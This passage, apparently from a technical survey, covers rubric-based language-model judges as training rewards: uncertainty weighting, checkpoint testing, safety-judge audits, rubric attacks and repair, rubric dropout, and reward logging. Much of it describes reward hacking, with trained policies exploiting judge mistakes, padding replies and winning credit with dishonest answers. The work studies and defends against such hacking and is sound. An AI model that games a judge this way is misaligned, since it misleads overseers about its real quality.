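Pan and colleagues do the opposite and give uncertain verdicts less weight. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), dates from October 2026 and needs no extra training of the judge. It has four steps:

1. The judge answers each criterion six times, with differently worded instructions that mean the same thing. The majority answer becomes the verdict.
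2. On about 2,000 labelled criteria from 200 prompts, the program computes the distance between the share of yeses and the true answer (1 or 0). If five of six answers are yes and the truth is yes, the distance is 1/6.
3. For a new criterion, the program computes the distance between the share of yeses and the verdict. The weight is roughly the share of calibration distances that are at least as large. This is a *conformal p-value*.
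4. The program divides each weight by the sum of the weights, then adds up the weights of the criteria that passed.

According to *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), keeping every answer whose p-value is high enough gives exactly the same prediction set as applying a threshold to the scores. URW instead uses the p-value as a weight and doesn't form a set.

#### What the theorem covers

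Pan and colleagues prove that, for any α, the probability that a verdict is correct and has a raw weight of α or less is at most α. For example, at most 5% of verdicts are both correct and have a raw weight of 0.05 or less. The theorem therefore limits how often the method gives a correct verdict a low raw weight.

The method does not prevent wrong verdicts from getting high weights. When all six answers agree, the distance in step 3 is 0. Every calibration distance is at least 0, so the raw weight is 1, the maximum. If the judge misses dangerous advice under all six wordings, its mistake gets full weight. The method can detect uncertainty only when the answers differ between wordings, which Pan and colleagues list among its limitations.

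The theorem also requires exchangeability, but the calibration examples come from a general collection of rubrics covering many domains, not from the benchmarks used for testing. The 2,000 labels include about ten per prompt, and labels for the same prompt are likely to be related, so they may provide less information than 2,000 independent labels would.

#### Results

Pan and colleagues tested URW on five sets of reply pairs with recorded human preferences. With each of three judges, it chose the preferred reply more often than equal weighting and four other methods on every set. The gains over equal weighting ranged from 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 62.5% with equal weighting to 75.9% with URW. Majority voting with equal weights reached 68.2%, and URW's weighting without voting reached 71.6%, so both parts helped.

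Rubric quality mattered more than weighting. On RubricBench, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the preferred reply 79.1% of the time with equal weights and human-checked rubrics. With rubrics written by a language model, the figure was 53.8%, and URW raised it only to 55.1%.

They also trained two small models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using a larger model from the same family as the judge.

| Model trained | Test | Equal weights | URW |
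|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Arena-Hard, win rate | 61.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 55.1% | 65.7% |
| GLM 4 9B | Arena-Hard, win rate | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GLM 4 9B | GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 33.3% | 50.0% |

These gains are large, though URW uses six judge calls per criterion while equal weighting uses one. The best competing method that also used the six wordings raised the first model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, to 69.8%. The win rate with URW was almost seven points higher because URW made better use of the same answers.

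#### A pass that lowers the score

URW's changing weights break a guarantee that fixed weights provide. Suppose the judge was unanimous and right on 90% of the calibration criteria. A unanimous verdict then has a raw weight of 1, and a verdict with one dissenting answer has a raw weight of about 0.1. Here are two replies to the same prompt, with a rubric of three criteria:

| | Yeses out of six | Verdicts | Raw weights | Score |
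|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 6, 1, 1 | yes, no, no | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1/1.2 = 0.83 |
| Reply 2 | 5, 5, 0 | yes, yes, no | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.2/1.2 = 0.17 |

The second reply passes every criterion the first one passes, plus one more, but its score is far lower. A person who reads only the verdicts would think the program had made a mistake. Here, changing a verdict from no to yes can lower the reward, although it is easy to prove that this never happens with a plain weighted sum.

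We can still prove a weaker claim, that the score never falls when one of the six answers on a criterion changes from no to yes and nothing else changes. The extra yes either gives a passed criterion more weight, gives a failed one less weight, or turns a fail into a pass. In the table, the second reply lost a yes on both the first and third criteria, so this claim doesn't apply to it. An engineer who uses URW should therefore state the monotonicity guarantee in terms of the tallies and log them.

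It is also better to leave a veto out of the weighting. If "contains no dangerous advice" were a weighted criterion, a verdict of "dangerous" with one dissenting answer would have a raw weight of 0.1 and hardly affect the score.

### Why training breaks the guarantee

All the conformal guarantees in this section require a new case to come from the same source as the calibration cases. When training updates the policy, new replies and runs come from a different source. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, including behaviour that scored well because a predicate was wrong.

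The problem begins before the first update. A guarantee that 95% of rewards are free of error holds on average across replies, but GRPO favours the highest-scoring replies in each group, and errors that raise the reward tend to be more common among those.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a version of this problem in which a car plans its route around a pedestrian. The car keeps a safety distance based on how far pedestrians have strayed from their predicted path. If the car then drives differently, the pedestrian reacts differently, and the old distance may no longer be safe. Their solution repeats four steps:

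1. Drive the current plan many times and score each run by the largest gap between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
2. Take a quantile of these fresh scores.
3. Add a margin for the planned change. The margin is the size of the change multiplied by a constant that limits how strongly the pedestrian can react.
4. Switch to the new plan and start again.

If the quantile is 1 metre, the constant is 2 and no control input changes by more than 0.1, the new safety distance is 1.2 metres. The guarantee so calculated already covers the new plan the first time the car uses it. In step 2, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter quantile so that the guarantee holds with high confidence for the particular runs collected. For a 5% failure rate and 95% confidence, this requires at least 600 fresh runs per update.

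The margin depends on a known limit on how much a small change in the plan can alter the pedestrian's path. Nobody has such a limit for a language-model judge, because changing one word of a reply can reverse the verdict. The parcel robot's detectors have the same problem if a slight change in camera angle can produce a false yes.

The engineer can still use the fresh calibration without the margin. To do this, the engineer freezes the policy, draws a batch of replies, has people label a random part of it and calibrates on that part. The labelled and unlabelled replies come from the same policy, so the guarantee holds for the rest of the batch. It no longer holds after the next policy update, when people have to label more replies.

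The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes three ways to get more use out of old calibration data:

- **Weighting.** If only the inputs have changed, and not the correct answer for each input, the engineer can give more weight to calibration examples that the new policy is more likely to produce. This suits language models, since they assign a probability to every reply. But the weights soon become extreme. If each of 500 words becomes just 1% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 145 times more likely, and a few examples then dominate the calibration. A new trick that the old policy never used won't be in the calibration set at all.
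- **A worst-case allowance.** Suppose the engineer knows that no event has become more than 3 percentage points more or less likely. Calibrating for 98% coverage then leaves at least 95% after the change. Someone has to justify the 3 points, and with a large change the sets become {yes, no} every time.
- **Adaptive calibration.** After each case, the program checks whether the set contained the truth. It makes later sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. This works for any kind of change, but it needs a true label for each case, and it guarantees only the long-run average. A policy could exploit an error for many updates before the sets catch up.

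Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training can weaken the exchangeability their theorem requires, and they suggest periodic recalibration or adaptive methods as future work. Their trained models still improved, but the theorem doesn't explain the improvement, because it no longer applies once the policy has moved away from the calibration data.

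## Testing the judged criteria while a policy trains against them

Like the conformal guarantees, an error rate measured before training applies only to the replies the policy wrote at that time. The judge's error rate can rise steeply during training even if its verdict on each individual reply stays the same.

In example A, g1 is met if the reply tells the person to call emergency services now. Suppose 30% of a policy's replies do this and the judge accepts all of them. The judge also accepts one in ten of the other replies because they use a vague phrase such as "get this looked at urgently". Training then removes every reply the judge rejects and keeps the accepted ones in the same proportions.

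| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call, accepted | 30% | 81% |
| Uses the vague phrase, accepted | 7% | 19% |
| Does neither, rejected | 63% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 100% |

The replies are much better than before, but the judge now accepts every bad one. The 10% figure was correct when it was measured, but it did not limit what could happen later. The judge's pass rate is now 100%, so the training reward does not show that a fifth of the replies fail.

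### A test for every checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved partway through training. The engineer can test each one in four steps:

1. Before training, choose a *reference panel*, a few stronger judges that measure the policy but never contribute to its reward. Judges from several developers are less likely to share mistakes. Set aside prompts that training won't use, and have people label some replies to check the panel itself.
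2. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer these prompts. Run the training judge and the panel on the same replies and compare their verdicts one criterion at a time. Both sets of verdicts go through the same formula, so any difference in reward comes from the verdicts.
3. Have judges that don't see the rubric compare the replies with those of the untrained model. The other steps can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.
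4. Stop training, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, when a rule written in advance applies.

One such rule is to stop once the panel's reward has stayed below its best value for three checkpoints in a row. Another is to stop if the training judge clears more than 2% of the replies that the panel calls dangerous. The rules must allow for sampling error. With 300 replies, a measured rate of 10% has a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%, and a change of less than about five percentage points between two separate samples may be due to chance. Writing the rules early helps because the training reward usually keeps rising, which makes it easy to argue for a few more steps.

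If an engineer uses the panel to pick the best of twenty checkpoints, the winner's score will be slightly too high, because it won partly by luck. Human labels on a fresh set of prompts give a fairer final score.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran a test of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, using either medical or science prompts with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Each run used a different combination, and they kept the other training settings the same. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

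Before training, they compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per domain.

| Judge | Domain | Agreement | Wrong yeses | Wrong noes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns, which Mahmoud and colleagues label false-positive and false-negative rates, are shares of all verdicts, since each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding. The error rates an engineer needs for a predicate are higher. If the panel accepts 30% of the criteria, the weak medical judge wrongly accepts 10.3/70, or about 15%, of those the panel rejects, and wrongly rejects 6.8/30, or about 23%, of those the panel accepts.

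During training, they tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts per domain after every 25 steps. They looked only at new credit, meaning criteria on which the training judge had changed its verdict from no to yes since the last checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of this credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N.

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel members answer no. Suppose a reply to the person with chest pain newly earns a yes on g1, g2 and g3 (weights 5, 3 and 2), and the whole panel rejects only g2. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

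| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

More capable policies had the same problem. With the weak medical judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate leaves out any credit that even one panel member accepts, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard it as a lower bound. However, it can rise even if the policy learns no new tricks. Replies vary between checkpoints, so some verdicts change by chance, and these changes make up more of the new credit as real progress slows. The panel's reward is therefore also worth checking. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy kept most of its real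 gains, but the second half of training added none, even though the training judge's score kept rising.

Scores on HealthBench, the physician-written benchmark, changed in a similar way when a separate grader assigned them. When the policy trained against the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and had barely changed by step 450, when it was 0.316.

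All the weights in these experiments were positive, so the formula doesn't cover a veto. For v in example A, the dangerous error is a wrong "no". An engineer can also count the prompts where the danger verdict changed from yes to no although the panel still finds danger in the new reply.

### The mistakes behind the credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of wrong credit from the four runs. They had a language model describe the structure of each mistake, and then sorted the descriptions into three classes:

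- *Partial compound* (36.0%): the criterion requires several things and the judge accepts some of them. In example A, a reply might get a yes on g2 for asking about symptoms but not medicines.
- *Implicit as explicit* (34.6%): the judge gives credit for something that the reply only implies. "This could be a heart attack" might get a yes on g1.
- *Imprecise verification* (29.4%): the judge accepts something related but different, such as "see your doctor today" for g1.

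The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that judging by rubric has general limits. The similarity may come partly from the analysis, since the same models described and sorted every case.

In the largest single group, almost a third of all cases, the criterion had two requirements and the judge checked only one. This happened even though the grading prompt told every judge to answer yes only if all parts of a criterion were met. This is another reason to split g2 into two criteria.

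### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint may cost too much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten replies to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy gives each reply, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
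3. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all replies.

If a reply averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, its gap is −0.3. A gap near 0 means the policy would write much the same reply without seeing the rubric.

The comparison is useful because the policy does well when the rubric is in its prompt. On medical prompts, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without it.

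In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best. The training judge's reward peaked at or next to the last checkpoint every time, so it gave no reason to stop training early.

The gap can't show which criterion the judge gets wrong. Because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, it also can't show that the rubric is missing something. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, although the replies had become worse by other measures.

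### When the rubric is incomplete

In that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
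|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including things such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could mislead.

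Training improved the policy mainly on the more heavily weighted criteria. The share of "include" criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average reply grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Replies also contained more false claims, but the share of "include" criteria met barely correlated with the *proportion* of claims that were false. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

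In the comparison without the rubric, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual mistakes and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply, which may explain some of their preference for the original model. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns correctness or things to avoid. The judges preferred the original model there on about 57% of the prompts with a clear winner in both comparisons.

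HealthBench is scored by rubric, so a higher score is only limited evidence that a policy has improved. The policy trained with the strong judge raised its HealthBench score by almost half, but judges without a rubric slightly preferred the original model on the same benchmark.

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical prompts, and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science prompts. But even a better judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. In example A, no criterion penalises a harmless falsehood, or a reply that puts "call an ambulance" after a page of explanation. The engineer can add a criterion that the instruction must come first, but should still keep the comparison without the rubric to look for other omissions.

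Mahmoud and colleagues state three limitations. The panel is made up of models, which may make the same mistakes as the training judges. They found a correlation between rubric weights and worse replies but haven't tested it by changing the weights. They also trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much results vary between runs.

The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labelled verdicts per domain, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76.3 on medical and 74.5 on science replies. So a difference of a few points on fixed data accompanied a sevenfold difference in wrong credit during training. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so the panel isn't necessarily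 right where the two disagree. This makes the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% less certain than the sharp rise under the weak judge.

### Testing a safety judge in four stages

The reward can also depend on a probability rather than a verdict. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability p that a reply is harmful and writes no explanation. Its *confidence* is the larger of p and 1 − p. Systems that use such a judge can keep its confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. A harmful reply that Jev confidently rates as safe then gets no second look. Lee and colleagues call this a *confident miss*, and their procedure checks for it in four stages:

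1. Before training, fix the wording of the question. Choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of confident verdicts on 100 labelled examples are right. For Jev this was 0.93.
2. Still before training, use human labels to find out which way the judge errs. Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 harmful replies and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. During training, have two reference judges look for harmful replies, and compare confident misses in the first 50 steps with those in steps 150 to 299.
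4. At the end, have people label a sample of replies.

The second stage also showed that adding another judge of the same type wouldn't help much. Two open safety classifiers had similar miss rates and missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 replies. If their errors were independent, the first figure would be about 3.

#### Share and amount

The third stage measures the harmful replies that the judge confidently misses, both as a share of all harmful replies and as an amount, which is a percentage of all replies to harmful requests. In the main run, about 1,030 of every 10,000 replies to harmful requests were harmful early in training, and 148 of those were confident misses. Later, about 300 were harmful, and 54 of those were confident misses. The amount fell by almost two thirds, but the share rose from 14% to 18% because training removed detected harm faster than missed harm. An engineer who tracked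 only the share would wrongly conclude that the policy was exploiting the judge.

A run passes if the amount clearly falls and fails if it clearly rises. If the change could be zero, the result depends on the human audit. Lee and colleagues used 1 − p as the safety reward in 11 runs, some of which also rewarded helpfulness on ordinary requests. The amount fell in all 11, as measured by the main reference judge. Seven runs passed, and the other four depended on the human audit, which covered only two of them.

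They then turned the same judge's probability, p, into a verdict, with a reward of 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The amount rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other, so both runs failed. Both policies did better than the original model on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, so an engineer who relied on that benchmark would have accepted them.

A binary reward gives a reply rated 5% likely to be harmful the same reward as one rated 45%, so the policy gains nothing by moving away from the borderline. It also produces more ties. All eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups of replies to harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability. But a fixed cut-off also restores the skeleton guarantees of a reward machine, so engineers face an awkward trade-off. The evidence comes from two runs of one model, and Lee and colleagues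 didn't test rewards with three or five levels.

They also replaced Jev with WildGuard, one of the open classifiers. The share of unsafe replies showed no clear change under the main reference judge, but under the other it more than doubled in one of the two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%. The main judge labelled only 18 of the 310 late replies behind this rise as unsafe. With the main judge alone, they would not have seen the possible rise. Nobody has checked these replies by hand, so it is unclear which judge is right.

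#### The human audit

Two people labelled 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two runs. Of 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but the main reference judge had flagged, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final labels. The reference judges had therefore overstated the level of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. But the two annotators agreed little better than chance (κ = 0.21), so many of these replies have no settled correct label. The audit also covers only the end of training, so it can't show whether the true level rose or fell.

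The annotators' final labels contained ten confident misses. The model that handled Jev's uncertain cases caught none of them, and two much stronger models caught only one each. Ten replies are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they suggest that stronger automated judges can't replace the human sample.

### When the judge changes

During the study, Jev's provider released a new version. After an update, Lee and colleagues rerun the offline checks, confirm that the old confidence threshold still meets its rule, and repeat the test during training with the new version. If a different judge replaces the old one, they repeat all four stages.

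Rescoring all 4,324 offline examples cost 14 cents. The old and new versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and the new one had 29 confident misses instead of 30. The threshold of 0.93 still met the rule, so they kept it. Reselecting the threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two examples, and fewer verdicts would have been rechecked for no good reason.

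When dangerous replies are rare, new misses barely change the overall agreement between versions, so high agreement isn't enough. The engineer should compare each type of error separately, as Lee and colleagues do with misses and false alarms.

Their test of the update under training is less complete. The runs with the old version trained a different model from the runs with the new version, so they don't isolate the effect of the update. The researchers also fixed only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other pass criteria from the results. Another team would have to apply those criteria to a new judge to find out how well they work.

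### Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

An engineer can look for gaps in a rubric before a policy finds them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics that language models had written for 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. An honest answer has to admit that the support is missing. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer designed to score well. The rubric failed if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and also went beyond a written list of what the evidence allows.

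One question asked for the exact probability that a drug prevents a disease, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full credit on that point for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The dishonest answer got 100 points and the honest one got 36.

On the main set of 150 tasks, the rubrics of eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time. On 45 harder tasks, rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims never failed, partly because the final check used the same lists. Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rates of three models on the harder tasks, but only to between 22% and 49%.

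The measured rates depend heavily on the model that makes the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only this model and kept the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33.3% with one model, 66.7% with another and 75.6% with a third. A team that compares two rubrics this way should use the same checking model for both and report which one.

Yang and colleagues use such attacks to improve the rubric. In their method, Rubric Armor, one model writes an answer that gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

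The resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the model wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so the attacks improved the rubrics. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the attacks come from one model, and a policy may find others over thousands of updates. Each repair also adds criteria, and people have to measure the judge's errors on them before training begins.

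### Dropping criteria at random during training

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a policy earns less reward by repeating the same trick. It scores all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

The experiments used a training judge and a stronger one that cost twenty times as much. Both graded the policy every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% with the stronger judge around step 240. Its score from that judge then declined while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science prompts, the score from the stronger judge fell more than 21 points from its peak.

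Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts. Dropping 30% to 50% worked best overall, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none in the medical test. Dropping similar criteria together helped further in every setting, because no near-copy of a dropped criterion was left to reward the same trick. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which replies differ most, did worse than changing nothing.

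Most configurations had a single training run, and the stronger judge isn't ground truth. The best scores were close, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it on medical prompts, and 69.8% and 67.5% on science prompts. Dropout mainly slows the decline in scores after the peak, so a team that already measures every checkpoint and stops training in time has less to gain from it.

Dropout also prevents an engineer from proving that "R = 0 whenever v = 1" holds for every reward the policy receives, because a dangerous reply can earn full marks at any training step that leaves out the veto v. *Rubric Dropout* mentions exempting certain criteria as a possible extension, and a veto should be the first one exempted.

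## Recording verdicts and auditing them

An engineer has to save what went into each reward when the program computes it. If training leaves out a random half of the rubric at each step, nobody can explain a reward afterwards without knowing which criteria counted. If the judge, prompt or weights change, the record also has to show which ones were used.

### What to record

An auditor checks rewards after the fact, and ideally didn't help to build them. For a reply to the person with chest pain that earned 0.7, the record might look like this:

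| Field | Entry | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Step 120, prompt 88, reply 2 of 4 | Find the replies it competed with |
| Input and output | The person's message and the whole reply | Answer the four questions independently |
| Criterion text | The exact wording of g1, g2, g3 and v | See which question each verdict answers |
| Judge | Version reported by the server, full prompt, sampling settings | Spot a change of judge |
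| Raw answer | Everything the judge wrote for each question | Check that the program read it correctly |
| Verdicts | g1 = 1, g2 = 0, g3 = 1, v = 0 | Recompute the reward |
| Weights | 5, 3 and 2 | Compare them with the approved rubric |
| Rule version | Version 7 of the scoring code | Run the same formula |
| Reward | 0.7 | Compare it with the recomputed value |

Storing a judge's raw answer along with the verdict lets an auditor tell real judgements from formatting failures. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot study in which about 24% of the answers from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't fit the format that the program expected. If a team's code turns such answers into a default "no", an auditor who has only the verdicts can't distinguish them from real judgements. An older Gemini version also disappeared from the cloud platform during the study, so recording a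 judge's version doesn't guarantee that anyone can run it again.

The parcel robot's record needs an entry for every step, with each detector's output and the machine's state. If the reward uses a belief over states instead of a single state, the entry must also include the probability of each state.

### Replaying the rule

The auditor replays a reward by applying the saved formula to the saved verdicts. This uses no neural network, so the result should match the logged reward exactly.

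Suppose the logged reward for this reply is 0.8, but the formula gives 0.7. The auditor replays other replies with v = 0 and compares the results.

| Criteria met | Recomputed reward | Logged reward |
|---|---|---|
| g1 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g1 and g3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| g1 and g2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding g3 to g1 raised the logged reward by 0.3, and adding g2 raised it by 0.2. The program must have swapped the two weights. The mistake affects only replies that meet exactly one of g2 and g3, so an auditor who replayed a handful of perfect replies would miss it. Replay takes very little computation, so it makes sense to replay every record. Replay can't detect a weight that someone typed wrongly into both the program and the log, so the auditor also compares the logged weights with the approved rubric.

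An auditor can use the same calculation to see how a different verdict would have changed the reward. With a yes on g2, for example, the reply would have earned 1.0. To work out the effect on training, the auditor also needs the rewards of the other replies in the group. Suppose the other three earned 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, as in the earlier GRPO example. The yes then moves the reply from 0.05 below the group's mean to 0.175 above it, so a wrong "no" on g2 would have led GRPO to make the reply less likely instead of more likely.

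Replay can't show what the policy would have written after a different update. With the robot, replay is limited even within a single run, because the robot's actions depend partly on the machine's state. If the auditor changes a yes on p to a no, the replayed run earns nothing, but the real robot might have responded to the no by going back for the parcel.

### Asking the judge again

Sending the saved reply to the judge again is a different test, because the judge may give another answer. Engineers usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the *temperature* (how randomly the model picks its words) to zero. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each with these settings, on tasks where the judge picks the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on one benchmark and 5.3% on another. On the first benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13%, while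 the least stable judge flipped up to 9.7%. The likely causes are how cloud servers batch and route requests, but Ayyagari didn't isolate them.

Most of the flips cancelled out in the overall rankings, but a reward depends on individual verdicts. If the replies in a group differ on only one criterion, a single flipped verdict can determine which reply training favours.

Judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

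If the judge gives a different verdict on the second attempt, the verdict is unstable, which is a good reason for a person to review it. It doesn't mean that the program miscalculated the original reward. The auditor should change nothing between attempts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates instability between identical runs from systematic bias, sensitivity to prompt wording and disagreement between judges. An auditor who gets a different verdict after switching to a newer judge and a tidier prompt can't tell which of these is responsible.

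A judge can repeat the same verdict and still be wrong. In its audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* found that each judge's scores were consistent but biased in a direction particular to that judge. Averaging more runs gave a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

### The judge's explanation

The reason a judge writes for its verdict can leave out something that influenced it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* by adding irrelevant labels to pairs of replies. In one test, they labelled one reply as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the text. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first reply 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but none of its written reasons mentioned the date. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual questions and never mentioned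 the date either.

The two exceptions were on the factual questions, where Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. Both still shifted by more than 30 points, and they hardly mentioned the date on creative writing. The six judges are now old, and they were choosing between replies instead of answering a yes/no question. Still, an auditor who had looked for this bias by reading explanations would mostly have missed it.

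A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, attached true, false and meaningless labels to summaries and found that judges' explanations shifted towards the labels. Both verdicts and explanations became much less sensitive to the labels when the judge had to write notes with quoted passages for each criterion, then score from those notes without changing them.

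Quoted passages help an auditor even if they didn't influence the verdict. If the judge quotes "see your doctor today" to support a yes on g1, the auditor can confirm that the reply contains these words and see that they don't meet the criterion.

But the cited passage may be only one of several reasons for the verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of refused requests, points out that when a refusal has several independent grounds, fixing only the cited one does not change the outcome. Similarly, a reply may contain two pieces of dangerous advice while the judge mentions only one. Removing the cited sentence and running the judge again would show that the verdict had another reason.

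### Which verdicts people should check

Replay can cover every record, but people can read only a sample. A random sample of all verdicts would contain mostly easy cases, so dividing the verdicts into cells and drawing from each one is better. Example A has four criteria, two possible verdicts and, say, three stages of training, which makes 24 cells. Each draw should take at most one reply per prompt, because replies to the same prompt tend to share errors.

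If the auditor checks n random verdicts from a cell and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the cell's error rate q is the value that solves

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a sample of 300 verdicts contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. When no errors are found in n checks, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean checks. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

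The limit applies only to the cell the sample came from. Spreading 300 checks evenly over 24 cells leaves 12 or 13 in each, and even if those checks find no errors, the cell's error rate could be more than 20%. In example A, the cell to check most thoroughly is "no" on v late in training, since each error there is a dangerous reply that was not vetoed. If 300 checks of that cell find no errors, at most about 1% of the cleared replies are dangerous, which could still be 10,000 replies in a run with a million cleared.

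High-reward replies deserve extra checks because training reinforces them. Suppose a checkpoint has 10,000 replies, 1,000 of them with a high reward. The auditor checks 200 of these and finds 20 with an undeserved yes, then checks 100 of the others and finds one. The raw share is 21/300, or 7%, which is too high because high-reward replies make up two thirds of the sample but only a tenth of all replies. Weighting each group by its share of all replies gives an estimate of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

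Confident passes also deserve extra checks by people, because a second model judge may repeat the first one's error. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three language-model judges 84 cases that one model had confidently got wrong. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these cases may be disputed labels rather than clear errors. In a similar sample of confident errors by Jev, 72 cases had been labelled by several people, who were unanimous on only 10 of them.

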